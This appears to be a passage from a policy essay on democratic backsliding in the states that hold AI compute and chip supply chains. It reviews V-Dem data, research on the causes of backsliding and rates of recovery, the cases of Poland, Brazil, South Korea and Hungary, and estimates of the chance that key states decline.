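The four states that matter most to the chip supply chain, the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan, all rate well above the United States. Their lead is similar on limits on the executive, where they score between 0.89 and 0.94 and the United States scores 0.75. They hold little of the world's AI compute and can't build a rival to the leading American models, but they can slow another country's efforts to do so. Epoch AI estimates that without foreign memory chips, such as South Korea's, Huawei's output of AI compute could be only about 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028.

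South Korea shows how quickly a rating can change. V-Dem's previous report listed it as autocratizing, after President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024. V-Dem now lists it as the closest of three countries to qualifying as a new democratizer.

The United Kingdom joined V-Dem's list of autocratizing countries in 2025. Its decline is mild, since the change in its Liberal Democracy Index score since 2015 isn't significant and it scores 0.90 on limits on the executive. Its role in AI is harder to pin down than Taiwan's, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish where companies are based from where the work happens, and caution that neither gives a government control by itself. Companies based in Switzerland, for example, hold nine positions in the supply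 chain, but only one of those activities takes place on Swiss soil. Vietnam's companies hold one position, while four are on its territory. British officials can inspect a laboratory in London and regulate what it does there, but they would have trouble stopping its owner from moving the work to California.

Israel's total is almost the same as that of the United States, but it scores higher on limits on the executive (0.85) and lower on the electoral index (0.69).

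India is the largest country on the list and the most worrying of those that still hold competitive elections. V-Dem classifies it as an autocracy, and its score has fallen substantially since 2015. A coalition of democracies that invited India for its size and engineers, as American governments have often wanted to do in other fields, would already be using the word "democracy" loosely.

The Gulf monarchies have never been democracies by any of these measures. Saudi Arabia scores 0.02 on the electoral index, below China's 0.07. The Gulf states' importance to AI comes from their money, energy and land for data centers, and it depends on regional peace. Epoch AI concluded in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, the Gulf's main shipping route, could disrupt Gulf investment in AI, though it probably wouldn't derail the wider expansion of compute. It is hard to say who would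 control an AI cluster in Abu Dhabi, because the chips would be subject to American export rules and the users might be American companies, but the police who could enter the building would be Emirati.

Freedom House gives China 9 out of 100, unchanged in 2025, so its rating has little room to fall. China has the only AI industry close to the American one, but it is far behind in both revenue and chips. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined. It also estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply.

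### Weighting democracy by compute

A world average of Liberal Democracy Index scores, weighted by each state's share of AI compute, would describe how democratic the governments with jurisdiction over the world's AI hardware are. V-Dem has a similar average weighted by GDP.

Epoch AI estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about three quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China had 15 percent. Its October 2026 figures, which cover all AI compute added since 2022, were 72 percent for the United States and about 10 percent for China. Epoch AI doesn't divide the remainder by country, so the calculation below gives it a score of 0.54, the average for the ten states other than China in the table above. The calculation also assumes that this average and China's score stayed the same.

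| | Share, May 2025 | Score, 2024 | Product | Share, October 2026 | Score, 2025 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.563 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.410 |
| China | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.006 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| All others | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.054 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.097 |
| Total | | | 0.62 | | | 0.51 |

The compute-weighted score fell from 0.62 to 0.51. If the American score had stayed at 0.75, the weighted score would have risen to 0.64, because China's share shrank. The United States accounts for four fifths of the 0.51.

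The guess about the other states has a limited effect. The October 2026 figure would be 0.56 if they were all as democratic as France and 0.42 if they were all like Saudi Arabia. The fall between the two dates would be 0.09 in the first case and 0.15 in the second.

The data on shares are a bigger weakness. The two sets of figures don't measure the same thing, and the 2025 figures come from a dataset that covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's cluster performance and that Epoch AI, its publisher, has since retired. Federal Reserve notes (2026) on the same data treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because China's computing infrastructure is opaque. Raising China's share in October 2026 from 10 to 15 percent, and reducing the other states' shares to compensate, would lower the total by about 0.025.

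Ownership of AI compute provides a check with consistent data. According to Epoch AI, the five largest American cloud companies owned 63 percent of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71 percent at the end of 2025. Multiplying each share by the latest American democracy score at the time gives 0.63 × 0.79 = 0.50 for early 2024 and 0.71 × 0.57 = 0.40 for the end of 2025. The companies' share of compute rose, but the share weighted by democracy score fell by about a fifth.

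Neither version shows who uses the machines. As *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes, many clusters are available remotely through cloud services, so a researcher in Nairobi can train a model in Virginia. Jurisdiction still matters, because the US government can order the cloud provider to cut off that researcher's access.

The compute-weighted average is so lopsided that it mostly reflects the score of the United States. If that score returned to its 2023 level of 0.79 and nothing else changed, the average would rise from 0.51 to 0.67. If it fell to Hungary's 2025 score of 0.32, the average would drop to 0.33, below the unweighted average for all countries.

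## Studies of what causes backsliding

Plans for advanced AI depend heavily on whether American democracy keeps declining, and on whether democracy in South Korea, the Netherlands or the United Kingdom could decline too. Neither question can be answered from democracy ratings, because they measure decline without identifying its causes. Political scientists have looked for causes mainly by comparing many countries over time and by running experiments on voters.

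### Rich democracies seldom collapse

Rich countries are more often democracies than poor ones. Przeworski and Limongi (1997), in *Modernization*, asked whether growing richer brings dictatorships down or whether democracies last longer once a country is rich. They classified the governments of 135 countries between 1950 and 1990 as democracies or dictatorships and counted how many democracies fell at each level of income. They left out six countries that depended mainly on oil. Incomes are in 1985 dollars, adjusted for local prices, and the last column assumes the yearly risk stays the same.

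| Income per person | Democracies that fell | Years of democracy observed | Yearly risk | Chance of lasting 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $1,000 | 9 | 72 | 12.5% | 7% |
| $1,001–2,000 | 14 | 245 | 5.7% | 31% |
| $2,001–4,000 | 12 | 334 | 3.6% | 48% |
| $4,001–7,000 | 4 | 341 | 1.2% | 79% |
| Over $7,000 | 0 | 619 | 0% | 100% |

Democracies last longer in rich countries. Dictatorships became more likely to fall as incomes rose to about $6,000, but above that level they grew more stable.

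The last row records no failures in 619 years, but the true risk to rich democracies could still be as high as about 0.5 percent a year, or 9 percent over two decades. The evidence is also weaker than that total suggests, because the years come from the same few countries.

Brownlee and Miao (2022), in *Why Democracies Survive*, repeated the analysis with data from 1920 to 2019. They estimated that an electoral democracy's chance of lasting twenty years is a little over one in three at an income of $1,000 per person, 75 percent at $10,000, and 97 percent at $20,000. Przeworski and Limongi had found no democracy that fell in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975, but Turkey's fell at an income 70 percent higher. Brownlee and Miao treat Turkey as an outlier, because 73 percent of the breakdowns since 2000 happened at incomes below half the Argentine level.

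Treisman (2021), in *Is democracy in danger?*, estimated each democracy's yearly risk of ending from its income, growth, years of democratic experience, neighbors and other factors. He put the risk for the United States at about 0.04 percent using Polity, an older democracy index, and 0.07 percent using V-Dem's categories. Using Polity, he estimated that Germany in 1932 was 115 times more likely to lose its democracy than the United States was in 2018. He reached the same conclusion in the published version, *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (2023).

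Some of the apparent effect of wealth may come from history, because a country's distant past can make it both rich and democratic. *Income and Democracy* (2009) compared each country with itself at earlier dates to remove such influences, and the link between income and democracy disappeared. The paper studied how democratic countries were rather than how long democracies survived, so its result weakens the case for wealth as a cause but does not contradict the counts in the table.

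A bigger problem for anyone planning around advanced AI is that these studies predict when a country stops being a democracy, and a government can escape the control of its courts and legislature long before that. Treisman reported that the richest country to have dropped out of V-Dem's liberal democracy category was Poland in 2016, at about $25,000 per person, and the longest-standing was Portugal in 2020, after 44 years. The United States exceeded both figures when it dropped out in 2025, with an income of $55,000 per person in 2018 and over fifty years as a liberal democracy.

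Brownlee and Miao's own figures support the same point, since 22 of the 30 countries that backslid between 2000 and 2019 remained democracies. They meant this as reassurance, but a critic replied in *The Value of Tyrannophobia* that American democracy could erode badly without breaking down. In *A Quiet Consensus*, Brownlee and Miao conceded that they had underestimated the harm backsliding itself does to human rights.

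Backsliding has been rarer in the strongest democracies. Kaufman (2025), in *Backsliding and Democratic Resilience*, counted backsliders through 2024 and found 3 among 36 liberal democracies (Hungary, Poland and the United States), or 8 percent, and 19 among 61 electoral democracies, or 31 percent. Most of the liberal democracies were also rich, and many belonged to the European Union, so the comparison can't separate the effects of wealth, good courts and EU membership.

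### Inequality

Rau and Stokes (2024), in *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, studied backsliding in 92 democracies from 1995 to 2020. They counted a country as eroding if its V-Dem scores fell significantly within five years both for the courts or legislature and for the press, civil society or elections, and if the leader's own power grab caused the declines. They found 23 periods of erosion in 22 countries, lasting nine years on average.

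They measured inequality in income after taxes and benefits with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 100 if one person has all of it. Each extra point was associated with roughly 7 percent higher odds that a country's democracy was eroding. The predicted probability of erosion was 4 percent for a country as equal as Sweden, 8.4 percent for one as unequal as the United States, and 31 percent for South Africa, the most unequal democracy in the data.

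The 8.4 percent is the probability that democracy is eroding in a given year in a country with the American level of inequality, including years when the erosion began earlier. Since these periods last about nine years, the yearly chance that a new one starts is closer to 1 percent at the American level of inequality and half that at the Swedish level. Countries in the sample were eroding in about 9 percent of all years, so American inequality helps explain why the United States is more at risk than Sweden, but it predicts roughly the same risk as in a typical democracy.

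Rau and Stokes's result held in more than 100 versions of the model, including versions that controlled for national income, polarization and the quality of the civil service. It also held when they compared each country with itself over time, which removes the effect of permanent differences between countries. How long a country had been a democracy made no difference, whereas Treisman found that long experience protected democracies from collapse.

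Other researchers disagree about inequality. Treisman found no significant link between inequality and democratic breakdown, and Ansell and Samuels (2018) found no clear evidence across countries that inequality damages the quality of democracy. They point out that inequality fell in Brazil in the 2000s without any improvement in its democracy, and that Turkey's democracy declined with no apparent change in inequality. Part of the disagreement may come from studying different outcomes, because inequality could make voters more likely to elect a leader who grabs power, yet not determine whether democracy then collapses. That wouldn't explain Ansell and Samuels's finding, though, since they studied the quality of democracy rather than its collapse.

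Rau and Stokes also found that democracy was more likely to be eroding in countries with more hostility between political camps. They argue that inequality probably contributes to erosion partly by increasing polarization, though adding either factor to a model that included the other improved its predictions. But they measured polarization with V-Dem's expert ratings, which Treisman had refused to use. He argued that experts who know a democracy collapsed will tend to remember the years before as divided. The ratings also make the United States in 2020 more polarized than Germany in 1932 or Rwanda in 1994. The evidence that polarization causes backsliding is therefore weaker than commonly thought.

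### Leaders who control the legislature

In their 2021 book *Backsliding*, Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman traced 16 cases and argued that polarization plays a limited role. It helps leaders who reject limits on their power get elected, but what those leaders can do in office depends on the legislature. The ruling party and its partners controlled the legislature in 14 of the 16 cases, and leaders used that control to pass laws that subdued courts and independent agencies. The exceptions were Brazil and the United States in Trump's first term.

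Kaufman's 2025 paper adds a comparison group that the book lacked, 13 countries where leaders of doubtful commitment to constitutional limits took office and no backsliding followed. The governing party held a legislative majority at some point in 20 of the 22 backsliding countries, but it lacked a majority in 10 of the other 13. In Eastern Europe and Latin America, polarization was about as severe in the countries that avoided backsliding as in those that did not. Rau and Stokes could still be right about polarization, because they compared all democracies, while Kaufman compared only countries that already had such a leader. Polarization may have had its effect earlier, by helping those leaders take office.

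Two features of Kaufman's method weaken his contrast somewhat. First, he used the largest share of seats the ruling party won at any time during the decline, and some of those elections came after the leader had begun to tilt the system. Venezuela's figure is 100 percent, from 2005, when the opposition boycotted the vote. Second, he and Haggard identified backsliders by falls in V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, which includes the legislature's power over the executive, so their definition of backsliding already partly includes a captured legislature. Hungary fits the causal explanation better, because Orbán's party won 68 percent of the seats in 2010, before the decline.

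Kaufman found little sign that the type of constitution matters. Among electoral democracies, 41 percent of presidential systems and 25 percent of parliamentary ones backslid. But four of the five parliamentary backsliders he counted became autocracies, compared with about half of the presidential ones.

A majority endangers democracy only if the party holding it will misuse it, and most parties won't. In *Walking the Talk* (2023), Juraj Medzihorsky and Staffan Lindberg of V-Dem tried to identify the dangerous parties in advance. They scored parties around the world on anti-pluralism, meaning weak commitment to democratic procedures and minority rights, and readiness to demonize opponents or accept political violence. Parties that scored high before taking office were more likely to damage democracy once they governed. Yet leaders who threaten democracy often fail to destroy it. Brownlee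 and Miao cite a count by the political scientist Kurt Weyland in which only 6 of 30 populist leaders in the Americas and Europe "suffocated democracy".

### Whether voters gave up on democracy

Aid agencies and politicians often say that democracy is losing support because it fails to deliver jobs, wages and security. *Misunderstanding Democratic Backsliding* (Carothers and Hartnett, 2024) tests this claim in 12 countries, including Hungary, India, Turkey and the United States, by looking at the five years before each election that brought a backsliding leader to power. Inequality was falling in eight countries and steady in the other four. Poverty was falling in nine. Growth was mostly stable, and Bangladesh, India, the Philippines, Poland and Turkey were doing well by world standards. Only Brazil, Hungary and Tunisia had suffered a major downturn.

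Most voters did not knowingly choose an autocrat either. Only three of the twelve winners had campaigned on plainly antidemocratic promises: Rodrigo Duterte in the Philippines, Jair Bolsonaro in Brazil and Donald Trump in 2016. Erdoğan ran in 2002 as a democratic alternative to the old parties. In Poland, the leader of the Law and Justice party had praised Orbán's model of government but kept quiet about it in the 2015 campaign. These cases help reconcile Carothers and Hartnett's findings with the research on anti-pluralist parties, because the warning signs were often in a party's record but not in its campaign.

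Carothers and Hartnett conclude that democracies failed to constrain ambitious leaders, and Carothers still held this view when he spoke on the *Democracy Paradox* podcast in October 2025.

Their case that voters didn't choose autocracy is convincing, but their economic evidence is less convincing because it has no comparison group. If poverty was also falling in most democracies that did not backslide, we learn very little from its fall in nine of twelve that did. On inequality they contradict Rau and Stokes, who found that countries were likelier to erode when their own inequality was higher. The two teams used different periods and countries, and it isn't clear who is right. "Failure to constrain" is also close to a description of backsliding, which consists of leaders escaping constraints. It explains backsliding only if someone can identify the weak constraints beforehand, as Kaufman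 tried to do with seats in the legislature.

### Voters and their own side's offenders

By the time leaders seek re-election, voters have seen how they govern. *Democracy in America?* (Graham and Svolik 2020) tested whether voters would punish undemocratic behavior.

In 2018 researchers asked 1,691 American voters to rate policies on taxes, school funding, immigration and marijuana, and to say which political practices on a list were democratic. One to three weeks later, each person chose between two fictional candidates for a state legislature, 16 times over. The researchers assigned the candidates' ages, professions, parties and policies at random. In four of the choices, both candidates' descriptions included a harmless detail, such as having served on a scheduling committee. In seven, one candidate instead held an undemocratic position, such as that the governor should ignore court rulings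 by judges appointed by the other party. The remaining choices had a different design. Because chance decided which candidate held the undemocratic position, the researchers could measure its effect on votes.

Taking an undemocratic position cut a candidate's share of the vote from 50 percent to 38.3 percent. The effect was weaker when the candidate belonged to the voter's own party. When both candidates held harmless positions, 63.1 percent of respondents chose their own party's candidate, and 54.8 percent still did when that candidate was undemocratic. The 8.3-point drop means that only 13.1 percent of the people who would otherwise have voted for their party abandoned it. Most respondents had correctly identified the practices as undemocratic, so they weren't simply confused.

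Graham and Svolik explain this with a simple model. On a single issue, a voter's liking for a candidate is:

−α × (distance between the voter's position and the candidate's)² − δ × M

Here α is how much the voter cares about the issue, δ is how much the voter cares about democracy, and M is 1 for an undemocratic candidate and 0 otherwise. Suppose positions run from 0 on the left to 1 on the right, with α = 1 and δ = 0.1, and the candidate on the right is undemocratic. If the candidates stand at 0.4 and 0.6, every voter up to 0.75 prefers the democratic one, including those between 0.5 and 0.75 who agree more with his opponent. If they stand at 0.2 and 0.8, only voters up to 0.58 do. Voters care about democracy equally in both cases, but when the parties are polarized, voters closer to the undemocratic candidate have to give up more on the issue to vote for the democratic one.

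The experimental results are consistent with this. Voters punished undemocratic candidates most when the two candidates' policies were alike, and strong partisans punished the other party's undemocratic candidates more than their own. When the candidates' parties and policies were combined as they typically are in real elections, the penalty was only 3.5 points. That would defeat a candidate who was heading for 52 percent of the vote but not one heading for 60, so safe seats protect undemocratic candidates.

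A real election provided similar evidence. On the eve of Montana's 2017 special election for the US House, one of the main candidates assaulted a journalist. Most of the state's registered voters vote by mail and had already done so. Graham and Svolik compared the shift between mail and election-day votes across precincts and found that voters punished the candidate only in politically moderate precincts.

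The main limits come from the artificial setting. The researchers stated each candidate's position as neutral fact, whereas a real politician denies it and friendly media defend him. But real violations may also get months of coverage. An experiment on Americans also can't show why one country backslides and another doesn't, since voters in stable democracies may be just as forgiving. Svolik and colleagues later ran similar experiments in seven European countries and found that voters on the illiberal right were the most tolerant of undemocratic candidates.

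The Strengthening Democracy Challenge, which published its results in *Science* in 2024, tested whether 25 short treatments could change the political attitudes of about 32,000 Americans. Many of the treatments reduced dislike of the other party. Fewer reduced support for undemocratic practices, and the most effective of those corrected false beliefs about what the other side wants or warned people about democratic collapse. But the study measured answers to survey questions, and voters who dislike the other party a little less may still vote the same way.

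The 2024 presidential election was a discouraging real-world test. Kamala Harris campaigned heavily on defending democracy and courted moderate Republicans, but Kaufman reports that Republicans made up almost exactly the same share of her voters as of Joe Biden's in 2020. He draws no firm lesson from this, because voters in 2024 were also angry with incumbents. Similarly, nobody can attribute the president's heavy losses in the 2026 midterms to concern for democracy without evidence about why people voted.

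### Social media and automation

There is little direct evidence that social media has caused democracy's problems, though many people blame it. None of the cross-national models described above includes it. In one experiment, economists paid Facebook users to leave the site for the four weeks before the 2018 midterms. The users became somewhat less polarized on political issues, but also less informed about the news. In another, around the 2020 election, researchers switched Facebook and Instagram users from algorithmic to chronological feeds for three months and found no significant change in polarization. Both experiments changed what only a small share of users saw, so they couldn't detect social media's effect on politicians and newspapers, which may be larger.

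On automation, the best-known study is *Political Machinery* (2018), by Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen. It found that Trump gained more votes in 2016 in areas where industry had adopted more robots, and estimated that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have gone to Hillary Clinton if the use of robots had not grown in the years before. But the election was so close that many other things could also have changed the result. Carothers and Hartnett cite other research that attributes Trump's victory more to anxiety about status and culture than to financial hardship. Even if robots did help him win, that would not explain what he was able to do in office. Losing office work to AI also might not push voters in the same direction.

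### Wealthy states that lead in AI

Inequality, national wealth and polarization changed little in the United States between 2023 and 2025, while V-Dem's score for the country fell by more than a fifth. These slow-moving causes may have made the fall possible, but something that changed faster must have triggered it.

Control of Congress is a more plausible cause, since it can change in a single election. Yet Republicans also held the presidency and both houses in 2017 and 2018, and American democracy declined much more slowly then. The difference may be how willing the president's party was to oppose him, which is harder to measure than seats and which the cross-national studies mostly leave out. When the new Congress convenes in January 2027, the president will lose the majority that nearly all the backsliders Kaufman studied had.

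*Democracy's Troubles Should Be No Surprise* (2026) argues that older theories of stability would have revealed the American danger. That is easier to claim in 2026 than it would have been in 2006, and Treisman's models, which rest on the best-supported of the old theories, gave the opposite answer. They may still be right about the event they were built to predict, since it would be extraordinary, on the historical record, for a country as rich as the United States to stop holding elections that a government can lose. But that record comes from economies in which money and skills were spread across many people and firms outside the state's control. This spread is Kaufman's main reason for expecting wealth to protect democracy, and AI could concentrate both money and skills.

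South Korea is the only other wealthy democracy with a large role in AI on Kaufman's list of backsliders through 2024, for the years 2008 to 2016. Its governing party held just over half the seats. In the Netherlands, home to ASML, a far-right party had joined the government by 2024, but its coalition partners could refuse to pass a law that weakened the courts. France's far right is the main opposition and could win the presidency. Much would then depend on whether it also won the National Assembly.

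British governments usually have a House of Commons majority of the kind Kaufman finds in nearly all backsliders, and the courts have survived. The United Kingdom has relied on its parties to choose leaders who accept limits on their power. If a party stops doing so, the country is less well protected than the Netherlands.

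## What usually follows once backsliding begins

V-Dem already lists the United States and the United Kingdom as declining, so for them the usual course of a decline matters more than its causes. V-Dem's researchers have found that about 80 percent of democracies that start to decline break down, but also that about 70 percent of recent declines reverse. These figures seem to contradict each other, but both are sound and they measure different things. A planner who knew only one would be far too pessimistic or far too optimistic.

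### Avoiding a decline and surviving one

*How democracies prevail* (Boese, Edgell and colleagues, 2021) splits democratic resilience into two stages. A democracy can avoid serious decline, as Switzerland and Canada have. If it does decline seriously, it can still stop before becoming an autocracy, as South Korea did between 2008 and 2016. A study that recorded only breakdowns would not distinguish South Korea in those years from Switzerland.

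One study using V-Dem's episodes counted a democracy as broken down if it became a closed autocracy, held an election as an electoral autocracy, or stayed an electoral autocracy for five years.

| | 1900–1992 | 1993–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Years in which a democracy could have started to decline | 2,186 | 2,188 |
| Declines that started | 37 | 59 |
| Yearly chance of starting | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| Declines that had ended by 2019 | 37 | 47 |
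| Ended without a breakdown | 8 (22%) | 11 (23%) |

In any given year, a democracy was very unlikely to start declining, though the risk rose by more than half after the Cold War. Once a decline had started, fewer than one in four democracies survived it.

Countries with strong courts and long experience of democracy were more likely both to avoid a decline and to survive one as democracies. Richer countries were more likely to avoid a decline, but once in one, their democracies were no more likely to survive. Having democratic neighbors was linked to survival during a decline, but not to avoiding one. These are correlations, and none of the democracies that broke down was as rich as the United States, so they can't show that wealth would fail to protect a democracy that rich. But they do suggest that planners shouldn't count on wealth to protect it.

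The breakdown rate is too high to use as a forecast for a country now in decline. It leaves out the 12 declines that were still under way in 2019, and a democracy can keep weakening for years without breaking down. A yearly rate avoids this problem by including the unfinished cases. Since 1993, democracies have spent 298 country-years in decline, with 36 breakdowns. That is about 12 percent a year, or a 23 percent chance that a declining democracy breaks down within two years and a 47 percent chance within five.

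Newer counts have the same weakness. Nord and Lindberg (2025) found that democracy broke down in 40 of the 49 declines since 1994 whose outcome was known, or 82 percent. Another 15 were unresolved, and if all of those democracies survived, the rate would drop to 62.5 percent. In their 2026 report, Nord and colleagues count 28 countries now in decline that were democracies when the decline began, of which 15 have broken down. Eight of the other 13 joined the list only in the last two years, so they have had little time to break down.

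The findings also depend on where researchers draw the line between democracy and autocracy. Mexico, one of the 15, is a borderline case, and in Brownlee and Miao's count most backsliders remained democracies.

### What V-Dem counts as a reversal

The 70 percent figure comes from *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025), which examines declines in every kind of state from 1900 to 2022. A decline counts as reversed if a new rise of at least 0.1 on the Electoral Democracy Index begins within five years of the decline's end. Since the mid-1990s, 32 of 46 finished declines have met that test, compared with 66 of 158, or 42 percent, before then. Nord (2025) later put the total for 1900 to 2023 at 102 of 198.

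Of the 98 reversals in the 2024 paper, 54 began in a state that was already an autocracy, as did about a third of the recent ones. A reversal also needn't produce a democracy. Argentina's index fell from 0.5 to 0.11 after the 1930 coup and rose to 0.28 by 1933, which counts as a reversal even though the elections were far from free. Tunisia also counted for a time because its president brought back elections after seizing power in 2021, though he designed them to legitimize his rule.

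The figure also leaves out the 40 declines still going on in 2022, including Hungary's, which had lasted more than a decade by then. If none of the 40 ever reversed, the rate would be 37 percent. Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues suggest that about 28 of them might reverse if the earlier pattern held, but the slow declines could well be less likely to.

The paper also shows how most declining democracies can break down even though most declines reverse. Of the 44 declines that began in a democracy and later reversed, 39 did so only after the country had become an autocracy.

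Nord and Lindberg's brief covers only declines that began in democracies, which is the group that matters for the entente strategy. Rounding their figures for finished declines since 1994 gives the following split:

| What happened | Share |
|---|---|
| Democracy survived | 18% |
| Democracy broke down, then returned | About 42% |
| Democracy broke down and had not returned | About 40% |

About 60 percent of these declines ended with a democracy in place, but most of those countries had become autocracies before recovering. Those years of autocracy are the problem for someone deciding who should hold advanced AI. (The brief also gives a survival rate of 22 percent, which doesn't match its count of 40 breakdowns in 49 cases.)

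V-Dem's 2026 report also gives 70 percent as the share of democratizing autocracies that have become democracies. That figure is based on ten countries and is unrelated to this one.

### Whether recoveries last

*The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) argues that V-Dem's researchers are much too hopeful. It examines whether countries that went from democracy to autocracy and back kept their regained level of democracy for five years. Before 1994, about 82 percent did. Since then, only two of 21 have, Mali and Malawi, and both had stopped being democracies by the sixth year.

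The test counts some recent recoveries as failures too early. Five of the 21 recoveries ended in 2022, the last year of the data, so nobody could yet know whether they would last. Excluding them, two of 16 lasted. Even if all five went on to last, two thirds of the 21 would have failed. The test also counts a recovery as failed if the country's electoral index drops by more than 0.05 in five years, which is half the fall V-Dem requires before it declares a decline. Some of the failures may be small dips in countries that remained democracies.

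The count excludes countries that stopped a decline before it became a breakdown, such as Poland and Brazil, but Bianchi and colleagues use both as examples, and their explanation applies to such countries too. Loyalists of the old government stay on in courts and agencies, where they can block reform. New leaders find the powers they inherited useful. Zambia's Hakainde Hichilema, whom his predecessor had jailed, decriminalized criticism of the president after winning in 2021, but his government later turned on dissenters. Support from abroad has also shrunk, as Western governments cut funding for democracy programs and Russia and China offered alternatives.

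The United States is the most awkward case for V-Dem's optimism. Boese and colleagues dated its decline from 2016, and in January 2025 Nord and Lindberg listed it with Brazil and Poland as a democracy that had stopped a decline in time. A year later, V-Dem reported that a new American decline, which began after 2023, was already the fourth largest in its group.

Volatility also undermines autocrats. Levitsky and Way (2023) argue in *Democracy's Surprising Resilience* that authoritarian rule is hard to consolidate, and that most of the countries that became democracies between 1975 and 2000 have remained democratic even after the favorable conditions that helped create them disappeared. Bianchi and colleagues' evidence is compatible with this. Together, the two works describe many countries that move back and forth between more and less democratic rule. Such a country might be a reasonable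 holder of advanced AI in one decade and a dangerous one in the next.

### Four recent cases

Poland's democratic decline began in 2015, when the Law and Justice party won power. The party refused to seat judges whom the previous parliament had chosen for the Constitutional Tribunal, the court that reviews laws, and appointed its own. A 2016 law let a minister hire and fire the heads of public television and radio. The decline ended with the October 2023 election, when a broad coalition led by Donald Tusk won a majority.

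Tusk's government has followed the rules, which has slowed it down. The Tribunal obstructed its media reforms. When parliament passed two bills to overhaul the Tribunal, President Andrzej Duda, a Law and Justice ally, worked to block them. In June 2025 voters elected Karol Nawrocki to succeed him. The same party backed Nawrocki, so an opponent of the government still held the presidential veto. According to Nord and colleagues, Poland has regained 0.23 on the Liberal Democracy Index since 2022 but has not returned to its 2015 level.

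V-Dem dates Brazil's democratic decline from the impeachment of President Dilma Rousseff and finds that it sped up after Jair Bolsonaro's election in 2018. Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva beat him in 2022 with the support of nine parties. Some of Bolsonaro's supporters, believing his false claim that the vote had been rigged, then stormed government buildings in the capital. The courts barred him from office and convicted him of attempting a coup, and he began his prison sentence in November 2025.

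Bolsonaro had added 438 military personnel to senior government posts, and prosecuting officers has since strained relations between the army and the civilian government. Many voters still believe the 2022 result was false. Lula's allies did badly in the 2024 municipal elections. In March 2026, Nord and colleagues expected that year's national elections to be decisive.

South Korea's crisis was much shorter. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of December 3, 2024. Members of the National Assembly, where the opposition had a majority, got into the building and voted within hours to end it. They impeached him eleven days later, and the Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025. Yoon's opponent, Lee Jae-myung, won an early election that June.

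V-Dem again classifies South Korea as a liberal democracy, and the country seems to have the least lasting damage of the four. But Yoon's attempt came less than a decade after the decline that Boese and colleagues cite as a success. Korean institutions have been good at removing presidents who overreach, but less good at keeping them from winning office.

Hungary is the only one of the four where V-Dem records a full breakdown. It was a liberal democracy when Viktor Orbán took office in 2010 and an electoral autocracy from 2018. Its score on the Liberal Democracy Index fell by 0.45, the largest ongoing decline in V-Dem's 2026 report. In April 2026 Péter Magyar's party won a landslide, with enough seats to amend the constitution (OSW, *Magyar's first 100 days in office*, 2026).

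*Orbán Is Gone, but His State Machine Remains* (Szelényi, 2026) lists what Magyar inherited. Orbán's allies still held many offices, including the presidency. A network of media outlets and institutes had depended on government advertising. The European Union was withholding €16 billion over rule-of-law breaches, and part of the money would lapse at the end of August. Szelényi describes a trilemma in which Magyar has to undo the damage quickly, keep the populists from returning, and respect constitutional norms.

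Global Rift's *Can Hungary Undo Orbánism Without Copying It?* (2026) reports that by the end of November, Magyar's government had removed the president and forced out the head of the Constitutional Court. Many Hungarians broadly support the effort, though analysts warn of a backlash, according to Hanson's *Can Peter Magyar Undo Orbanism Without Repeating It?* (2026). Like Magyar, Orbán began with a majority large enough to rewrite the constitution and acted legally. Whether Magyar leaves behind judges who can rule against him will be a better sign of democratic recovery than how fast he acts.

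Poland and Hungary show the two sides of a dilemma that Bianchi and colleagues describe. A new government that follows the old rules leaves its opponents' appointees in place for years, but one that removes them sets a precedent for the next government to do the same. For AI, the powers a new government inherits include surveillance tools such as Pegasus, the phone spyware that the previous governments of both countries bought.

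Elections ended three of these declines, after roughly six years in Brazil, eight in Poland and sixteen in Hungary. The American opposition has now won both houses of Congress, but that is a smaller change because the president stays in office. Nord and Lindberg note that legislatures can do very little to halt a decline once it has started. South Korea is a partial exception, though its legislature was resisting a sudden, public act.

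### The chance that a key state starts to decline

Several plans for advanced AI rely on states that are not declining now, especially those in the chip supply chain. If a democracy has a chance h of starting a serious decline in any year, it avoids one for T years in a row with probability (1 − h)^T. The chance that it starts to decline at some point within T years is therefore:

1 − (1 − h)^T

The data from Boese and colleagues for 1993 to 2019 give an annual rate of h = 59/2,188, or 2.7 percent. At that rate, the probability over ten years is 1 − 0.973^10, or 24 percent.

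That rate is the average for all democracies, including poor and very new ones, while the chip-making states are rich and have strong courts. Kaufman finds three backsliders among 36 liberal democracies, which implies a lower rate. If those declines were spread over about 25 years, h is 0.35 percent a year. This may be too low today, since five of the ten countries V-Dem added to its list in 2026 were liberal democracies when their declines began.

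The table applies both rates to a single state and to a group of four, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The exponent for the group is 4T, which assumes the four states are independent.

| Years from now | One state, h = 2.7% | At least one of four | One state, h = 0.35% | At least one of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 20% | 0.7% | 3% |
| 10 | 24% | 66% | 3% | 13% |
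| 24 | 48% | 93% | 8% | 29% |

The states' outcomes aren't really independent. Wars, recessions and pandemics hit many countries at once, and politicians copy tactics that have worked abroad. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all rely on American protection and face the same pressure from China. The finding that democratic neighbors help a declining democracy survive also implies that one country's failure makes its neighbors' failure more likely.

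This dependence makes it less likely that at least one state declines and much more likely that they all decline together. Take four states that each have a 24 percent chance of declining within ten years. If they are independent, the chance that at least one declines is 67 percent, and the chance that all four do is 0.3 percent. If they always decline together, both chances are 24 percent. Real states lie somewhere in between. Simultaneous decline is the greater threat to O'Keefe's plan, in which allies could restrain the United States by withholding chips and machines.

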